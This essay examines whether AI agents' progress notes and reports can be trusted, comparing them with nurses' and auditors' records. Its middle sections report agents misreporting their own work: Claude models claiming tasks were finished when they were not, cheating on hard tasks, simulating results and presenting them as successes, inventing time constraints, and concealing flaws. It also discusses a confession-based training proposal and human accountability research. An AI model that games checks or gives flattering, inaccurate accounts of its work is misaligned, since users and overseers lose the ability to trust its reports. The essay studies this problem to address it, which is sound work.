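# Accountability and reputation in the records AI agents keep of their own work

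## How people and AI agents keep records of their work

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on a very large amount of writing to produce text) that works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a file editor or a web browser. It also keeps records of its work, such as progress files, memory entries, handovers to other agents, and a final account for the person who set the task. People in many jobs write similar records, and a nurse or an auditor who signs a false one can lose a licence, a lawsuit or their reputation. An agent does not obviously face any such loss. Its training also rewards work that scores well, and a flattering record may raise the score. How much either fact affects what agents write about their own work is debatable, and the answer depends partly on how well the risk of loss keeps people's records accurate.

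### Why agents need notes

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines agents in *Effective context engineering for AI agents* as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". The model produces a request, for instance to open a file or run a program. The software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the text so far. The model then reads that text and produces its next request, and so on until the task ends. The software, not the model, keeps the transcript, which is the full record of messages, tool calls and tool results. *Scaling Managed Agents*, also from Anthropic, describes a system in which the transcript is an append-only log, meaning that the software adds each event at the end and does not change earlier ones.

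A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a task that runs for hours can exceed it. A larger window only partly solves this, because models recall details less accurately as the text grows. Anthropic attributes this partly to the models' design, which relates every token (a word or piece of a word) to every other. A text of n tokens contains n² such pairs, so doubling the text quadruples the number of pairs.

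One remedy is compaction. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the model summarizes the older part of a conversation, and the summary replaces that part. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and leaves out tool outputs that seem redundant. The agent then continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently.

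The tool results are the evidence of what happened, and the summary is the model's account of that evidence. After compaction, the agent works mostly from the summary. Anthropic points out that the older messages can be recovered only if someone has stored them, so whether anyone can check the summary against the tool results depends on the software. OpenAI offers developers a form of compaction in which people can't read even the summary, because the software encrypts it. The company's documentation describes it as "not intended to be human-interpretable".

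Agents also write notes (here, any text an agent writes for its own later use or for another agent). Long projects usually spread over several sessions, and each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", as VentureBeat quotes Anthropic. Anthropic's *Memory tool* gives the model a folder of files that outlast the session. Under a standing instruction, the model must check the folder before doing anything else, record its progress as it goes, and assume that its context could vanish at any moment. For software projects, Anthropic recommends that the agent set up a progress log and a checklist of features in the first session. In every later session, the agent reads both at the start and updates the log at the end. Under the same guidance, agents should mark a feature complete only after checking that it works from end to end, so that the log stays trustworthy.

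Agents also keep notes on work other than software. When engineers had Claude play a Pokémon game, it kept tallies over thousands of steps, recording for example that 1,234 steps of training in one area had gained eight levels out of a target of ten. An error in that tally would mislead only Claude itself, later in the game.

Some notes go to another agent. A lead agent may divide a research job among sub-agents, which each work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand. The lead agent sees little besides these summaries. Finally, the report is the account of the work that an agent gives the user, who set the task.

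An agent's writing can be read by a later session of the same agent, another agent, a user or, during training, a grader, which is the person, program or model that scores the work. The next session and the user can both read a progress file in a project folder, as can a grader if the training setup includes the folder, whereas only the model can read an encrypted summary. If a habit of writing for one reader carries over to text meant for another, we will learn little from the label "note" or "report" about how far to trust the text.

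### A chart entry and a progress note

Take two short records, both invented. At 14:00 a nurse writes a patient's blood pressure, pulse and temperature on a chart and signs the entry. On the same afternoon an agent that is building a booking website ends its session by adding a line to the progress file: "Booking form finished, all tests pass." (Tests here are small programs that check whether the software does what it should.)

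Suppose both records are wrong. The nurse was busy, took no readings at 14:00 and copied the figures from 10:00. The agent last ran the tests when 38 of 40 passed, then edited the code to fix the two failures and did not rerun the tests. One of the two still fails. A careful note would have read "38 of 40 passed, attempted a fix for the other two, not yet rerun".

| | Nurse's chart entry | Agent's progress note |
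|---|---|---|
| Whom can a reader name as author? | One registered nurse, from the signature | A model and perhaps a session number; behind them the company that trained the model, the developer of the software around it and the user who started the run |
| Who may check it? | Colleagues on the next shift, the employer, the regulator, a court | The next session, the user, anyone who holds the transcript |
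| When would the error surface? | At the next set of readings, years later in an inquiry, or never | At the next test run, when a customer tries to book, or never |
| Who would pay for it? | The patient first; then the nurse, up to loss of the right to practise | The user and the user's customers; perhaps the companies involved, in lost business |

The agent's note is much easier to check than the nurse's entry. Anyone can rerun the tests in a few minutes, and the transcript will show that the last run came before the last edit. Nobody can go back and take a blood pressure at 14:00, and a hospital ward has no log of everything the nurse did that afternoon. But the nurse's entry is tied to one identifiable person who could still face consequences for the error long after the shift, and the agent's note is not.

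Those consequences can take years to arrive. In May 2022, a hospital trust in Scotland wrote to the Nursing and Midwifery Council (NMC), the UK regulator for nurses, about a nurse who had left earlier that month. According to a hearing document (NMC, 2025), the trust alleged that in September 2020 the nurse had failed to record observations for two patients and had falsified scores afterwards. In another case, a panel found that in May 2021 a care home nurse had recorded giving a patient several medicines that she had not given. *'Dishonest' Hemel Hempsted nurse struck off after falsifying patient records* (Day, 2025) reported four and a half years after the entries that the regulator had struck her off. An AI agent's session is usually over within hours or days, but a wrong note may remain in its records long afterwards.

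### Accountability, and what a signature adds to it

Accountability is a relationship between an actor, who must explain and justify their conduct, and a forum, which can question the actor and pass judgement. The actor may then face consequences, including penalties. The forum may be a superior, a court, a professional association or an audit office. This definition follows Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a much-cited article on European government.

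Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include penalties. Some think that reporting and debate are enough. Bovens includes penalties, arguing that the possibility of a sanction separates being held to account from merely volunteering information. In his view, a forum that never punishes anyone can still hold people to account if it could punish them. He prefers the broader word "consequences" because an ombudsman with no power to fine can still get things put right, and because forums sometimes reward people.

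Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the same three parts to AI but argues more firmly that there is no accountability without a sanction. His example of a complete mechanism is clause 61 of Magna Carta. Any four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a complaint to the king and demand redress, and the twenty-five together could enforce it by force of arms. Kun argues that today's AI too often escapes both questioning and sanction. His remedy is mostly to make a responsible party, such as the developer, answer to the forum. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, ask instead what it would take for the software agent itself to give accounts and answer for them. They also cite a useful distinction from Fox, a writer on transparency. An institution that must answer questions has soft accountability, which becomes hard only when someone can also impose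 sanctions or compensation.

The nurse's position has all three parts. Her employer or the NMC can ask for an explanation, a panel can cross-examine her, and the panel can end her career. A user can also ask the agent "did you run the tests after your last edit?" and will get a reply. But if the session has ended, the model that replies has only the notes and whatever part of the transcript the software supplies, so its answer may repeat the original mistake. It is also not immediately obvious what a penalty for the agent would be.

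A transcript alone does not make an agent accountable. Bovens separates accountability from transparency because making records open does not oblige any forum to examine them. An agent whose complete transcript is available but unread is transparent in his sense, but nobody is holding it to account.

A signature ties a record to a person. The signer loses nothing by signing at the time, but a forum can later use the signature to find out whom to call. *The Code* (2015), the professional standards of the Nursing and Midwifery Council, requires nurses to attribute every entry to themselves, with a date and time, and to complete records "accurately and without any falsification". The Royal College of Nursing asks for a signature on handwritten records and accepts digital ones if a reader can trace them to the person who gave the care. A similar federal rule for US hospitals, the eCFR's *Condition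 of participation* for medical record services, as it stood in July 2021, required the person responsible for a service to date, time and authenticate each entry, and required the hospital to keep the records for at least five years.

Liability is exposure to a formal consequence, such as damages, a fine or removal from a professional register. It can fall on someone other than the writer. The NMC requires every nurse to have an indemnity arrangement, so in practice an insurer or employer will bear much of the cost of a claim, but no insurer can take over the loss of registration.

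Reputation is what people expect of someone based on past conduct, and it can be damaged without a court. Bovens mentions Edith Cresson, a former European commissioner whose public image and career collapsed under publicity about nepotism allegations. Groups have reputations too, and the NMC requires nurses to uphold their profession's. Either kind of reputation can affect how a person writes a record only if later readers can connect the record to the writer or the profession.

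The word stakes covers all of this from the writer's side: whatever the writer personally stands to lose if the record proves false.

### Training, and two separate questions

Companies first train a language model to continue ordinary text, and then usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, often many times, and a grader scores each attempt. The grader may be a person comparing two answers, a program that runs tests, or another model that checks the work against a list of criteria. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

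The score can depend only on what the grader sees. If the grader only runs the 40 tests, the agent's description of the booking website won't affect the score. But a grader that reads only the final report cannot tell a finished website from an unfinished one with a confident description.

This leaves two separate questions about an agent's records. Does anything push agents toward accuracy, and does anything push them toward optimism, meaning accounts that make the work look better than it was? An agent with nothing to lose will not necessarily exaggerate.

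A writer with nothing at stake and no wish to impress may still be careless and misread one test result in ten. If 100 tests passed and 100 failed, this writer's record would list about ten failures as passes and about ten passes as failures, so it would be inaccurate but not biased toward either result.

Let p be the share of failures that a writer records as passes, and q the share of passes recorded as failures. The careless writer has p = q = 0.1. Pressure toward accuracy lowers both rates, while pressure toward optimism raises p relative to q. A lack of stakes would explain why both rates are high, but not why p would exceed q.

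Only the error rates in each direction show whether a writer is biased, because the raw number of errors can mislead. If 180 tests pass and 20 fail, the same careless writer, misreporting about 10% of each, will record about 18 passes as failures and two failures as passes. The writer will look pessimistic despite having no bias.

Even a clear gap between p and q would not establish its cause. In a project where most tests pass, a writer who records the usual result without looking will record nearly every failure as a pass. The nurse who copied the 10:00 readings to save time made this kind of error, and the copied figures would hide any deterioration since the morning. A one-sided record therefore shows that the errors are biased, but other evidence is needed to tell whether the bias comes from a reward for looking successful or a habit of writing down the usual result.

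A writer can be under pressure to keep an accurate record and to falsify it at the same time, and the consequences the writer faces can create either pressure. A nurse who fears punishment for a missed dose has a reason to give it on time and, if she has already missed it, a reason to record it as given. A penalty for poor work strengthens her reason to falsify the record, while a penalty for false records weakens it. For an agent in training, a score that drops when the task fails works like the penalty for poor work. Unless the grader also checks what the agent wrote, the score includes no penalty for false records.

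## Three views of what shapes an agent's account of its own work

Suppose the agent building the booking website writes "all tests pass" while one test still fails. One explanation is that the agent loses nothing by writing a false line. Another is that its training rewarded lines like that one. Some researchers at OpenAI start from the idea that training can also reward an agent for admitting what went wrong, whether or not the agent has anything to lose. Some of these views are compatible, since an agent could have nothing to lose and also be under pressure to look successful. But they lead to different remedies and rest on different claims about people and machines.

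### Missing stakes

People often take care because they expect someone to ask questions later. Kun quotes Bovens as saying that actors foresee that a forum may judge them badly and adjust what they do beforehand. A nurse who may have to defend a chart entry years from now has a reason to take the reading today. According to the missing-stakes view, an agent has no such reason, because it has nothing to lose at a later hearing.

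This matters more when the writer is also the main source of information. Whoever carries out a task knows more about it than the people who will judge it, and those people often need that person's cooperation to learn the details. Kun treats accountability as a way of managing this imbalance. He says a forum can penalize an actor for refusing to answer, as well as for what the answer reveals. He thinks the imbalance is worse with AI, because even professionals cannot follow much of what happens inside these systems.

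Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, explain why penalties that work on people may fail on agents. They want societies to give some AI agents a limited legal status, so that a court has something to act against when nobody can find a responsible human. But agents lack what they call "identity friction". A person can't easily change their fingerprints or their circle of acquaintances to escape a punishment, so the regulator that struck off the care home nurse could rely on her remaining the same person. An agent could copy itself and obtain new credentials. Leibo and colleagues compare this to a "phoenix company", which closes to shed its debts and reopens under another name.

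A penalty must also take away something the offender has. Leibo and colleagues cite Salib and Goldstein's argument that AI systems without property rights have nothing to lose, so nobody can deter them. An agent that owned assets could lose them, as a corporation can.

Leibo and colleagues list four things that sanctions do. They deter others, satisfy people's wish for justice, take a faulty agent out of operation, and reform the offender. An operator can already do some of this to an agent that writes false notes, by shutting it down or, if the operator is the company that made the model, by retraining it. Neither step requires that the agent mind. But shutting down an agent comes after the false note, and only deterrence gives a writer a reason to be careful at the moment of writing. (Retraining can change what later versions of the agent write, and the other two views are largely about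 that.)

Responsibility is also diluted when several companies supply the parts of one agent. The underlying model may come from one firm, later training from another and data from a third. Leibo and colleagues liken this to credit assignment in machine learning, the problem of working out which part of a system to adjust after a mistake. No part gets adjusted if nobody is responsible for receiving the error signal. In the booking example, the user might fix the broken form without the companies ever learning that the note was wrong.

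A philosophical article, *AI assertion*, goes further and sets two conditions for being able to assert anything. The speaker's outputs must have the function of describing things, and those who deal with the speaker must be able to sanction it. The second condition follows from treating assertion as a social practice with rules. On this account, an agent that nobody can sanction asserts nothing when it writes "all tests pass", even though the line has the form of a statement, so a reader would be mistaken to take it as the agent's word.

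Kun, like Leibo and colleagues, writes about AI conduct in general, such as lending decisions and stock trades, so applying their argument to progress notes extends it. The hardest case for Leibo and colleagues is an agent with no traceable owner, such as one that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. The people and companies behind the agent on the booking website do have something to lose, but none of them writes the note. The missing-stakes view also doesn't explain why the errors would tend to be optimistic.

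### Misdirected pressure

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay by Ryan Greenblatt from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes the fullest case that agents are under pressure, but toward the wrong thing. Greenblatt disputes that current models are well aligned, in the sense of genuinely trying to do what they are supposed to do. He finds that belief common, especially among employees of AI companies. He bases his argument mostly on his own work with two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

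Greenblatt's most detailed example is a programming job. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which lets a program start other work while it waits for something to finish, and to make it possible to interrupt the program at various points. The model wrote a sensible plan that included testing. It then added asynchronous versions of most functions but left the program using the old ones. It added no way to interrupt the program and ran no tests of the new code. The existing tests passed, but only because the code they tested had not changed. In its report, the model described an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it again did part of the job without mentioning that the rest was undone.

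In several of Greenblatt's other examples, the model didn't mention a problem until he asked. One agent ran a script to set up new computers and reported that the task was done, even though the script had printed errors showing that it had failed. In another case, he had agents write a set of questions that should take several steps of reasoning to answer, but the first version gave away one of the intermediate answers in the question itself. The agent showed him a neatly formatted sample and raised no concern, yet it named the flaw at once when he asked if there were any issues. He also had a model merge the results of several parallel attempts at a task whose aim was to raise a number. One attempt had plainly cheated. A careful reader could have worked this out from the model's summary, but the model didn't point it out, and Greenblatt wasted time building on the cheat.

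Greenblatt writes that on large, loosely specified tasks, Opus 4.5 quite consistently left parts undone and then claimed to have finished. Its reports often contained long lists of completed work, sometimes with checkmarks. If a gap appeared in a report at all, it was usually in a limitations section whose wording hid that the model had skipped something. The missing parts were usually the harder ones, where a reader could not easily tell whether the work was complete. He almost never saw a model say it was unsure whether it had done a good job. When a model admitted failure, it tended to blame something outside its control, sometimes by calling a merely difficult result impossible.

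Greenblatt's instructions to fix this had limited success. He gave the agent a checklist to complete before stopping, and it skipped steps. He told it to have a second agent review the work, and when the reviewer found gaps, the first agent cited time constraints that did not exist. He then added software that let the agent stop only after it printed a set sentence saying, roughly, that it had thoroughly completed the task and the checklist. Sometimes the agent printed the sentence when it was false. Greenblatt calls that statement clearly a lie, although elsewhere in the essay he writes that he has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a direct and obviously intentional way. The two remarks are compatible only if a model can produce such a false sentence without real intent.

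Unfinished work became less of a practical obstacle with Opus 4.6. Greenblatt attributes this mostly to its larger context window, which holds one million tokens instead of 200,000, because the trouble tends to begin late in a long session. But he saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, and on some kinds of very hard task it cheated well over half the time. For example, when he had models build working attacks on software, which is a normal part of security research, they sometimes simulated most of the attack and presented the result as a full success.

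Having a separate copy of the model review the work helped in straightforward cases. In harder ones, the first agent's write-up sometimes persuaded the reviewer that the work had succeeded, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Reviewers' assessments of quality could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that cheated accomplished less but looked better. He estimates that, where the problems were worst, his tailored mix of instructions and checks resolved about 80% of one aspect and about 50% of a related one.

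#### His explanation

Greenblatt calls the underlying tendency apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the model tries to appear to have performed well, across many kinds of task and possibly at the expense of other aims. He distinguishes this from reward-seeking, in which a model works out what the grader will reward and acts on that belief. He suspects that much, perhaps most, of the behaviour comes from a collection of habits that happened to score well in training.

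Greenblatt thinks the main cause is reinforcement learning on tasks that are hard to check. He tentatively guesses that training rewarded models for skipping the parts where they might visibly fail and for not mentioning that they had skipped them. Suppose a job has ten parts. One attempt completes eight, fails visibly at two and reports both failures. Another completes the same eight and reports only on those. A grader who knows the job only from the report may well give the second attempt a higher score. Greenblatt suspects a similar reason for the models' reluctance to test a whole program end to end, since failed tests may have gone along with low scores in training.

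LessWrong, the forum where the essay also appeared, has curators who recommend posts. The curator's notice, printed among the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, puts the argument about graders in a general form:

1. Training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart.
2. On hard-to-check tasks, the grader can't tell work that is successful from work that only looks successful.
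3. Both strategies therefore earn the same score on those tasks.
4. Looking successful is cheaper than being successful, so training ends up producing models that aim at looking successful.

These models will still do good work on easy-to-check tasks, because they can only look successful on them by succeeding. The argument depends heavily on the last step, because equal scores alone would not lead training to favor either strategy. Something else must favor the easier one, such as a penalty for long answers or the model finding the easy route more often as it tries things out.

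Greenblatt attributes the behaviour to "subconscious" drives (his quotation marks), motivated reasoning and confabulation, in which a model produces a plausible story without knowing it is false. He does not think the models are sabotaging anyone's work or pursuing a hidden goal. He thinks the tendency would do the most damage in safety research, which is very hard to check and for which AI companies may come to depend on AI systems. He believes the problem would ultimately be catastrophic if left unsolved.

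#### The limits of his evidence

The essay draws on Greenblatt's own use of the models and on what others have told him. He often gives agents very difficult work that is hard to check, and he lets them run unsupervised for long periods. He expects fewer of these problems in ordinary programming where a person follows along. He assumes that most of his points hold for other companies' models, but some people have told him that overselling is less of a problem in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. His own work changed at about the time Opus 4.6 came out, so he can't cleanly compare the two models. For many of his examples, he isn't sure whether the model had a bad tendency or lacked the ability to do better. He describes parts of his account as guesses and "psychologizing".

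Greenblatt is cautious about how models explain their own motives. When he questioned Opus 4.5 about the invented time constraints, it answered that it had been looking for an excuse to stop. He gives this answer little more weight than another model's reading of the same transcript, because he doubts that Opus 4.5 can observe its own workings well enough.

#### His forecasts

Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that this behaviour will be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be one of the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it will be virtually eliminated. Both figures concern tasks as hard for the models of April 2027 as his tasks were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, so a newer model's honesty on the old tasks would not be enough to confirm the forecast. He is fairly confident that models will stop quitting early for no good reason, but much less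 sure that they will stop overselling their work, which is the part that concerns records. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist in work that is very difficult to check, where even experts often disagree.

### Replies to Greenblatt

The most detailed reply came from an AI lab employee whom another participant calls Sam. Sam accepted the description and came away believing that the behaviour was more common than it had seemed. But Sam argued that the behaviour comes from learned rules of thumb rather than strategy, which makes it easier to detect and less dangerous than the kinds of misalignment many people had expected by now. Sam wrote that models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly, though models this capable could have schemed against their overseers or systematically covered up mistakes. Greenblatt agreed with much of this, including the point about admissions,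 but he was not confident that anyone would notice if models covered up mistakes at a very low rate.

Another commenter gave a counterexample from Anthropic's published model documentation. An agent running on Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had never started one of its subtasks. When the user asked why the subtask was taking so long, the agent invented technical details and said that checking on the work would delay it further. A reply pointed out that such cases came from various snapshots (versions saved during training), not necessarily from the final model. Sam conceded that early snapshots had taken active steps to conceal mistakes in rare cases, and found this terrifying to read.

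One reader, a programmer, reported that several times a week Opus 4.6 broke something and then claimed, almost always without checking, that the test had already been failing. Another commenter tried Opus 4.7 when it came out a few days after the essay and found it better, particularly in being less prone to solving only part of a problem. That is weak early evidence for Greenblatt's forecast, because the commenter did not report giving Opus 4.7 tasks as hard for it as Greenblatt's had been for the older models.

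Wei Dai distinguished two problems that can look the same from outside. A model may not try very hard because it cares more about appearing to succeed, or it may try hard and make innocent mistakes. Dai suggested that the innocent mistakes could be more serious, because people already notice the lack of effort even on easy tasks. If companies fixed the lack of effort, models might still produce solutions that are wrong but look good both to people and to themselves. A model's report on such work would be sincere but wrong, and neither stakes nor a better reward for candour would obviously help, because the model would not know it had anything to admit.

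Someone who runs an AI security company described a remedy that is close to the missing-stakes view. The company puts much of its effort into arranging each task so that the model gets a strong impression that people can check every aspect of the work afterwards. The commenter calls this setting up the stakes, although nothing happens to the model if the check goes badly. The company also has trouble with models that search customers' code for security flaws and, when they find none, report trivial or meaningless problems. Finding a flaw counts as success in this job, so a model trying to appear successful will make the customer's code look worse than it is. This complicates any test for optimism, because an agent can report favorably on its own work while being pessimistic about everything else.

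Another reader compared the models with people in large organizations, who also hide mistakes and exaggerate their competence, even though they have careers to lose. The reader suspected similar causes, since fooling an interviewer helps a person get hired or promoted, much as fooling a grader helps a behaviour survive training. The reader thought the problem might be easier to fix in AI, because models are much easier to change than organizations.

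### Honesty without stakes

Fear of punishment can lead a nurse to hide a missed dose. An agent has no registration or career to protect, so it may have one less reason to hide its mistakes, though writers on accountability worry about this lack of stakes.

In *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) base a proposal on a related idea. All four authors work on the proposal at OpenAI. After its main answer, the model produces a second output, a confession, which a grader scores only for honesty. The authors compare this to giving the model an anonymous tip line on which it can turn itself in. The comparison is deliberately inexact in one respect, because a model that cheated on the task keeps the score it won by cheating and earns a further reward for admitting it.

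They hypothesise that telling the truth will usually be the easiest way to score well with the confession grader, though they do not claim that the grader is impossible to fool. They illustrate this with a programming task that is too hard for the model. An honest attempt has a 10% chance of passing the tests, while a cheat has a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so training will favour the cheat. The model must then confess. Even if a denial would also fool the grader half the time, admitting the cheat will score better on average as long as the grader can verify a true admission more than half the time.

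Barak and colleagues give reasons to expect that it can. A model that has cheated can show exactly how it did so, and checking that one claim is far easier for the grader than searching a whole answer for every possible fault. In their view, deliberate and blatant cheating should be the easiest kind to confess convincingly. Confession should then work less well for the innocent mistakes that worry Dai, and Barak and colleagues do find that models more often fail to confess when the cause was genuine confusion.

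The rule that the model keeps its first score is essential, as the same figures show. Each output scores one if it succeeds and zero if it does not. A model that cheats and denies it can expect 0.5 for the task and 0.5 for the confession, a total of 1.0. If it admits cheating, it can expect 0.5 plus the chance that the grader verifies the admission. At a 90% chance, the total is 1.4, so admitting scores higher than denying. But if an admission cancelled the task score, as people who confess often lose whatever they gained, the total for admitting would fall to 0.9 and denying would score higher. Even certain verification would only produce a tie. The proposal works by separating the reward for candour from the penalty for bad work, which human institutions find hard to do.

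Greenblatt's observations give this view some support, although he does not hold it. When he asked a model "did you complete the full instructions?", it typically answered immediately that it had not, so much of the information missing from the reports could be recovered by asking. He also concludes that a model able to answer at once may have known at some level that the work was incomplete when it reported otherwise. A human user needed only to hint that something was missing to get an admission, whereas an AI reviewer that raised the same gap often got excuses.

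He also doubts that asking questions can replace better behaviour. A check tends to work less well once people optimize against it, and users want the work done properly, not just an honest account of why it wasn't. Barak and colleagues partly agree. Confessions report misbehaviour after the fact and do not prevent it, and a model might answer every question truthfully while revealing nothing about problems nobody thought to ask about.

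### Where the views part

The three views disagree about six matters of fact.

1. *Do stakes make human records accurate?* The missing-stakes view assumes that they do, since it explains the faults of agents' records by the absence of something that works on people. If fear of punishment leads people to hide mistakes about as often as it makes them careful, agents are missing less than the view supposes.

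2. *Can an agent have anything to lose?* Leibo and colleagues think that institutions could give agents lasting identities and assets that a court could seize. If such arrangements would change what agents write, the lack of stakes is a gap in the law and could be closed. If penalties mean nothing to the model that does the writing, they will have to work through the people and companies behind it.

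3. *Do agents' reports err toward optimism?* Pressure to look successful should make agents record a larger share of failures as successes than of successes as failures, especially on the parts of a job that are hardest to check. Greenblatt describes many flattering errors, but he did not count how often models reported a success as a failure.

4. *Does training cause the optimism?* Greenblatt blames the way graders score hard-to-check work. If he is right, changing what the grader can see or reward should change the reports. Optimism could also come from limited ability, or from the habit of writing down the usual result without looking.

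5. *Do the same pressures reach notes that agents write for themselves?* A model that had learned only to impress graders might keep accurate notes where it expected no grader to look. Greenblatt describes a more general tendency, and he has seen misleading write-ups deceive other agents that later worked on the same project.

6. *Can honest reporting be trained or enforced without personal stakes?* Barak and colleagues expect candour to win because an honest admission is easy to make and easy to verify. That leaves open how far it extends to mistakes the model has not noticed, and to ordinary notes and reports that no one scores for honesty.

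## Do signatures, liability and fear of exposure make human records accurate?

The missing-stakes view depends on the claim that stakes keep people's records accurate. A nurse who signs a chart is under at least three pressures. Her signature identifies her as the author, a regulator or court can penalize her for a false entry, and the fear of being found out gives her a reason to check the figures before she signs. These pressures usually occur together, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters. Researchers have partly separated them through experiments and studies of government rule changes.

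### How each pressure is supposed to work

A signature lets a later reader find the writer. Signing might also remind people of their duty to be honest, and that reminder could work even on a form nobody reads.

Liability can push a nurse who has missed a dose toward an honest entry or a false one, depending on the penalties and the chance of discovery. Suppose she receives a penalty P if she reports the missed dose. If she records the dose as given, she receives no penalty unless someone finds out, in which case she receives P plus a further penalty F for the false entry. If the chance of discovery is d, her expected penalty for the false entry is d(P + F), which is lower than P whenever d is less than P/(P + F).

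If P is 10 days' pay and F is 30, she gains by hiding a mistake as long as the chance of discovery is below 25%. Doubling P to 20 raises that threshold to 40%, which gives her a reason to hide mistakes she would previously have reported. Raising F to 90 but keeping P at 10 lowers the threshold to 10%. If P is zero, she has no reason to hide anything. Most nurses have scruples and do not calculate like this, and a higher P also gives them a reason not to miss the dose. The number of false entries could therefore go up or down when penalties for mistakes rise.

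Fear of exposure affects people before anyone has read the record, through the anticipation that Bovens describes. Psychologists have studied it far more than signatures or liability, usually by telling some participants that they will have to explain their answers to someone.

### Expecting to explain oneself

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed this research to identify when accountability reduces bias, when it has no effect and when it makes bias worse. Tetlock, a psychologist, later told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. In the forms that help, which he called quite specialized, people must expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

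The audience's views matter because people tend to avoid mental effort, and someone who knows what the audience thinks can simply adopt that opinion. When a junior auditor must explain a stock valuation to a manager who has already called it fine, the easiest course is to agree. If the manager has said nothing, the junior has to think about objections from several directions and is more likely to notice evidence that doesn't fit. In one of Tetlock's experiments, people who expected to justify a decision about a legal case remembered the evidence better and did not give extra weight to whatever they had read first.

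The timing of a review matters for a similar reason. A nurse who knows at the start of a shift that a colleague will review the chart can take the readings more carefully. If she hears about the review after filling in the chart, she can only correct or defend her entries, and people often defend them. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability made people more defensive and more likely to put more resources into a failing course of action.

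The effect of accountability also depends on whether the audience judges the process or the outcome. A supervisor judges the process by asking how a nurse took a blood pressure reading, and the outcome by asking why the patient's pressure is still high. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen cite evidence, including Lerner and Tetlock's review, that judging the process helps people in a range of tasks, whereas judging the outcome has mostly had harmful side effects. They add that process accountability may help only when a task requires people to weigh all the available information.

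People can game both outcome accountability and process accountability. Tetlock and Mellers describe division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz who received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. The managers produced steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and paying in advance for services they had not yet received, which harmed the company as a whole. Managers of intelligence analysts could similarly improve their accuracy scores by adding easy predictions or reclassifying errors as "almost right". A process review can also become a ritual in which people put their effort into looking rigorous. Tetlock and Mellers conclude that an organization has to weigh these risks against each other, and that a measured amount of outcome accountability can offset some of the failures of process accountability.

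One benefit on their list is especially relevant to an agent's report on its own work. People flatter themselves less when they expect to explain and defend their self-ratings to someone else. So accountability can reduce optimism as well as carelessness.

Later reviews also find mixed effects, though some are more favourable. *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* covers 266 experiments published between 1970 and 2016 and reports many desirable effects on individual decisions. The most common finding is that accountable people take longer to decide. The review cautions that laboratory results do not always carry over to public administration. Hall (2015) emphasizes the "dark side" of accountability, including flawed performance evaluations and more stereotyping by age.

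Accountability has had mixed effects on accuracy in experiments with working professionals. Accountable Governance, a research group's website, describes a test in which professional regulators judged a case with conflicting and incomplete information. Accountability led them to take more time and recall information more accurately, and they did not give undue weight to what they had read last. But when staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement, accountability sometimes led them to stress information that the people they answered to would find acceptable, even if other information was more accurate. *Do the Right Thing*, the article about that experiment, contrasts the result with laboratory findings. People at work often know what their superiors want to hear, so Tetlock's condition that the audience's views be unknown may be hard to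 meet.

Most of these experiments measure how well people think, which is only part of what makes a record accurate. A nurse can judge a patient's condition correctly and still write down something else. Tetlock and Mellers distinguish what people say they think from what they actually think, and accountability can change either one without the other.

### Signing at the top of the form

For several years, the best-known evidence about signatures concerned where on a form people sign. In *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports*, Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) proposed having people sign at the beginning instead of the end, so that signing would bring honesty to mind before they decided whether to cheat.

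The most striking result came from car insurance forms on which customers reported their odometer readings. A customer who understates the distance driven can expect a cheaper policy. According to Collins, in *A default of disbelief*, customers who signed first appeared to have driven 2,427.8 more miles per car than those who signed last, a difference of 10.25%. Various government agencies moved the signature on their forms after the paper came out.

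Later experiments did not reproduce the finding. In *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*, Kristal, Whillans and colleagues (2020), a team that included the original paper's five authors, tested the same idea in somewhat different ways in five experiments with 4,559 participants in all, and found no effect. They also found no effect when they directly repeated one of the original laboratory experiments with a large sample and a plan registered in advance. They concluded that signing first was unlikely to be a simple way to make reports more honest. Mazar (2023), one of the original authors, notes that the direct repetition left out the control condition, and dates the journal's retraction notice for the 2012 paper to 13 September 2021.

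Even if the result had held up, it would have shown little about accountability, because everyone in the comparison signed and the insurer could trace each form to a customer either way. The experiment tested whether signing works as a moral reminder. Current evidence suggests that signing a form does not by itself reduce cheating in laboratory tasks, whether people sign at the top or the bottom. In several other laboratory and online experiments, however, people who explicitly promised to be honest before a task cheated less than people who made no promise. If that holds up, the words of the promise may matter more than the signature under it.

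### Naming the auditor

Rules about auditors give a better test of whether identifying a writer improves a record. An audit firm examines a company's accounts and issues a report on them. One partner leads the work, but for a long time the report in many countries carried only the firm's name. A new British law required the lead partner to sign personally for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

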